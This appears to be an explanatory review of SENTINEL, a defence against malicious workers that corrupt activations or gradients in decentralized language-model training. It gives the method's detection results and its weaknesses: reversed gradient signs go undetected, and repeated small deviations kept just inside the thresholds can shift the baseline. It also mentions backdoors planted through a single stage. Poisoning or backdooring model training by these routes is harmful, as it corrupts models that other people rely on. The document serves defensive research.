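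*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) described two attacks of this kind, in which a malicious stage reverses the signs of its activations or sends back random noise. The published version, *Position*, added a defence with a "100% detection strategy". According to *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), that defence has a second worker repeat each worker's calculation, which halves the speed of training.

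### Comparing each message with a running average

Dolatabadi and colleagues work at Pluralis Research, the company that built Agora. Their method, Sentinel, repeats no calculations. All messages between stages pass through trusted machines called verifiers.

1. **Warm-up.** Only honest workers take part in the first 1,000 rounds, while the verifiers learn what normal messages look like.
2. **Running averages.** For each stage, the verifier keeps one running average of the activations from all replicas and another of the gradients. In each round, the old average keeps a weight of 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, so the averages cover roughly the last ten and five rounds.
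3. **Distances.** The verifier measures the distance between each new message and the running average in four ways.
4. **Thresholds.** It flags the message if any of the four distances is unusual for that stage, and leaves flagged messages out of the running average.

The four measures are

- the mean absolute difference between coordinates,
- the mean squared difference after rescaling both vectors to mean 0 and standard deviation 1,
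- the share of coordinates with opposite signs, and
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both vectors onto random directions and compares the distributions of the results.

Against a mixture of attacks, the F1 score was between 56% and 79% with a single measure and 88% with all four.

Because the replicas process different text, even honest messages lie some distance from the running average. The verifier therefore checks whether that distance, measured as the mean absolute difference, is typical. Suppose the running average is (3, −2, 2, −3) and an honest worker sends (2, −3, 3, −2). Every coordinate differs by 1, so the mean absolute difference is 1.0. If the middle half of recent differences lie between 0.9 and 1.1, with a median of 1.0, their interquartile range is 0.2. The verifier accepts a message if its difference is within k interquartile ranges of the median. With k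 = 1.5, the limits are 0.7 and 1.3, so the honest message passes.

If the worker reverses the signs and sends (−2, 3, −3, 2), the difference is 5.0, and the verifier flags the message. It would also flag an exact copy of the running average, because a difference of 0 is below the lower limit. Krum and FABA, by contrast, favour messages close to the centre.

For normally distributed distances, k = 1.5 would flag about 4% of honest messages on each measure. The verifier therefore keeps adjusting k to meet a target rate of false positives among recently accepted distances. For activations in the main experiments, the target was one in 10,000. But the verifier uses only the last 100 rounds, which with eight replicas gives at most 800 distances. It can therefore meet the target only by widening the limits until they include all of these distances.

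### Inherited errors and repeated violations

When a verifier flags an activation, it still forwards the message but signals later verifiers to ignore anything unusual in that batch. During the backward pass, the verifiers send the affected workers the running average of earlier gradients instead of the real gradients. When a verifier flags a gradient, it also sends the running average to the earlier stages. If more than half of a stage's workers look abnormal in the same round, the verifier treats this as a change in normal activations and clears the flags.

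The verifier counts each worker's violations and bans the worker at the fifth, or immediately if a distance is about 100 times the threshold. The count falls by one after 100 consecutive rounds without a violation. A worker could therefore send one false message every 101 rounds and never be banned, but the verifiers would limit the effect of each message they flagged.

### What has to be honest

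Sentinel assumes that the verifiers, the first stage and the last stage are honest. The first stage handles the text and the last calculates the loss, so an attacker at either end could falsify the training data or the loss. In the experiments, the second-to-last layer was also honest.

Trusted verifiers are cheap if the system already has trainers to relay messages. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that each trainer costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker. However, Pluralis has since changed Agora's design. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* reports that workers sent activations directly to one another in a 13-billion-parameter test in September 2026. The remaining central service handles only records such as registration and progress, according to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, so it could not check activations. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* explains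 that an earlier public run, with 7.5 billion parameters, checked only the integrity of the participants' code.

The replicas must also process similar text. The organiser can arrange this, but a batch in a rare language could still make honest activations look abnormal at every stage.

Finally, fewer than half the workers at each stage may be Byzantine. An honest majority overall doesn't ensure this. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment to p stages with r replicas each gives every stage an honest majority, except with probability δ, if the total number of Byzantine workers is at most

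rp/2 − p√((r/2) ln(p/δ)).

With δ = 0.01 and the main experiments' 16 stages and eight replicas per stage, this number is negative, so the result guarantees nothing. If each worker has a 25% chance of being Byzantine, the chance that at least one of the 16 stages lacks an honest majority is about 86%. The experiments avoided this problem by fixing the number of malicious workers at each stage. With 100 replicas per stage, the formula would allow about 31% of all workers to be Byzantine.

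### The convergence theorem

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is at most the sum of three terms. The first shrinks as 1/T, the second comes from gradient noise, and the third is proportional to ζ², where

ζ = εGτ/(L(1 + ε)).

Here ε is the Byzantine fraction at the stage and τ is the threshold. L limits how fast the distance can change as the message changes, and G limits how much the later layers can amplify an error. A tighter threshold therefore gives a better guarantee.

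The third term remains however long training lasts, so the theorem does not rule out a permanent error caused by undetected workers. That error could be large, because G includes the product of the amplification factors of all the later stages. If each of 14 later stages can double an error, that product is about 16,000.

The proof also has a gap, because it shows that a small enough change to a message always passes the test but then assumes that every change that passes is small. In the example, the message (4, −1, 1, −4) also differs from the running average by 1 in every coordinate and has the same signs. It therefore gets the same result as the honest message on two of the four measures, although it differs from that message by 2 in every coordinate. The other two measures may catch some changes of this kind, but the proof doesn't show that they catch all of them. The theorem therefore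 applies to undetected workers only if their errors are small. It also assumes a fixed threshold and a simpler optimiser than the experiments used.

### Detection by type of attack

The main experiments trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 rounds on 128 workers. Two of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious, and a quarter of all malicious workers attacked at a time. The table shows F1 scores in per cent and the final loss on C4, a collection of web text. Without an attack, the loss was 3.82.

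| False messages | Activations: F1 | Loss without Sentinel | Loss with Sentinel | Gradients: F1 | Loss without Sentinel | Loss with Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 100 | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100 | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| Random values | 100 | 7.78 | 3.83 | 100 | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| 100 rounds old | 94 | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100 | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Added noise | 88 | 3.89 | 3.83 | 100 | 10.81 | 3.83 |
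| "Invisible" noise | 100 | 7.68 | 3.83 | 88 | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| All signs reversed | 100 | 4.11 | 3.82 | 0 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1% of signs reversed | 100 | 4.67 | 3.83 | 0 | 3.98 | 3.99 |

Sentinel took six or seven rounds to ban a worker in most of the successful cases, slightly more than the five violations required. It failed on reversed gradients, probably because gradients are positive about as often as negative, so their running average is close to zero. A reversed gradient is then about as far from the average as the original.

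The "invisible" noise is inspired by *A Little Is Enough*, but it replaces the message with random values that have a similar mean and spread. Different attackers' errors therefore point in different directions instead of forming that paper's small coordinated shift.

Results were similar in larger and more varied tests. When three of eight workers were malicious and used different attacks, F1 was between 87% and 90% on three datasets. In the test with the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, Sentinel found 69% of the malicious workers and F1 was 80%. The loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. Another test used a smaller model with 256 workers.

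Dolatabadi and colleagues also ran Sentinel for 2,500 rounds on 128 separate cloud machines, with random routing between stages. It banned no honest workers and found between two-thirds and three-quarters of the malicious ones. But with random routing, a malicious worker that escapes detection can corrupt the running averages of many verifiers, which may then flag every honest worker at that stage.

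### False positives and collusion

Sentinel banned no honest workers in most of the main tests, but there were serious exceptions. When attackers reversed 10% of activation signs on another dataset, FineWeb, Sentinel caught all 24 malicious workers, but only 51% of the workers it banned were malicious, so it also banned 23 honest ones. The final loss was no worse, but those honest workers would have lost their place in the run.

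A model with 1.2 billion parameters did worse when attackers sent old activations. Sentinel found every attacker, but only 37.5% of the workers it banned were malicious. That was also the share of malicious workers at each attacked stage, so banning everyone at those stages would have given the same result. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that Sentinel needs to produce fewer false positives in this setting.

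In the collusion test, three of eight workers at each stage were malicious, and the number attacking at the same time varied. Detection remained effective when up to 60% of the malicious workers attacked together, but false positives rose significantly beyond that. The attackers sent invisible noise, so they coordinated their timing but not the direction of their errors. The test therefore doesn't show how Sentinel would handle several workers that all push activations in the same direction.

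### Weak attacks over a long run

Dolatabadi and colleagues plotted F1 against loss for more than 75 attack settings, by their count, and conclude that Sentinel catches the most harmful attacks while weaker ones may get through. The detailed results support this for attacks that wreck training. Across the three datasets, 42 of the attacks raised the loss above 4.5 without a filter, and Sentinel found every malicious worker in all 42.

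However, they are too generous in describing the missed attacks as having a "negligible impact". Reversing 1% of gradient signs, which went undetected, raised the loss by 0.17, so the model gave the correct next token about 16% less probability on average. In a separate run without attacks, training for six times as long lowered the loss by 0.47, so the harm from the attack was more than a third as large as that improvement. Oddly, the attack also did more harm than reversing all the signs, so the size of a change to a message is a poor guide to the damage.

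A model with a low loss can also contain a hidden backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev et al., 2026) found that an attacker can plant one by controlling a single stage.

The evidence on long runs is limited. In tests of 30,000 rounds with two models, F1 was between 81% and 89%, and the final loss was at most 0.1 higher than without an attack. Half the workers at each stage were malicious, but only one attacked at a time. Another test used attackers that knew the method and pushed their messages steadily towards a fixed target. This attack was strong enough to raise the loss to 7.8 without a filter, but Sentinel caught all the attackers.

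Weak deviations repeated by many workers could do more harm than these tests suggest, because Sentinel doesn't add them up. Each running average covers a whole stage, but only over a few rounds. Each worker's record counts only violations, so a worker that always stays just inside the limits has no violations on its record. Its messages also enter the running average and the history that sets the thresholds, so several such workers could gradually shift what the verifier treats as normal.

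Keeping a longer record for each worker would catch some of these attacks, as summing gradients does in SafeguardSGD. Suppose a worker's distances in the worked example stay between 1.1 and 1.3, below the upper limit, and average 1.2. If honest distances are independent and normally distributed around 1.0, an honest worker's average over 100 rounds has a standard deviation of about 0.015, so an average of 1.2 would be more than 13 standard deviations above the expected 1.0.
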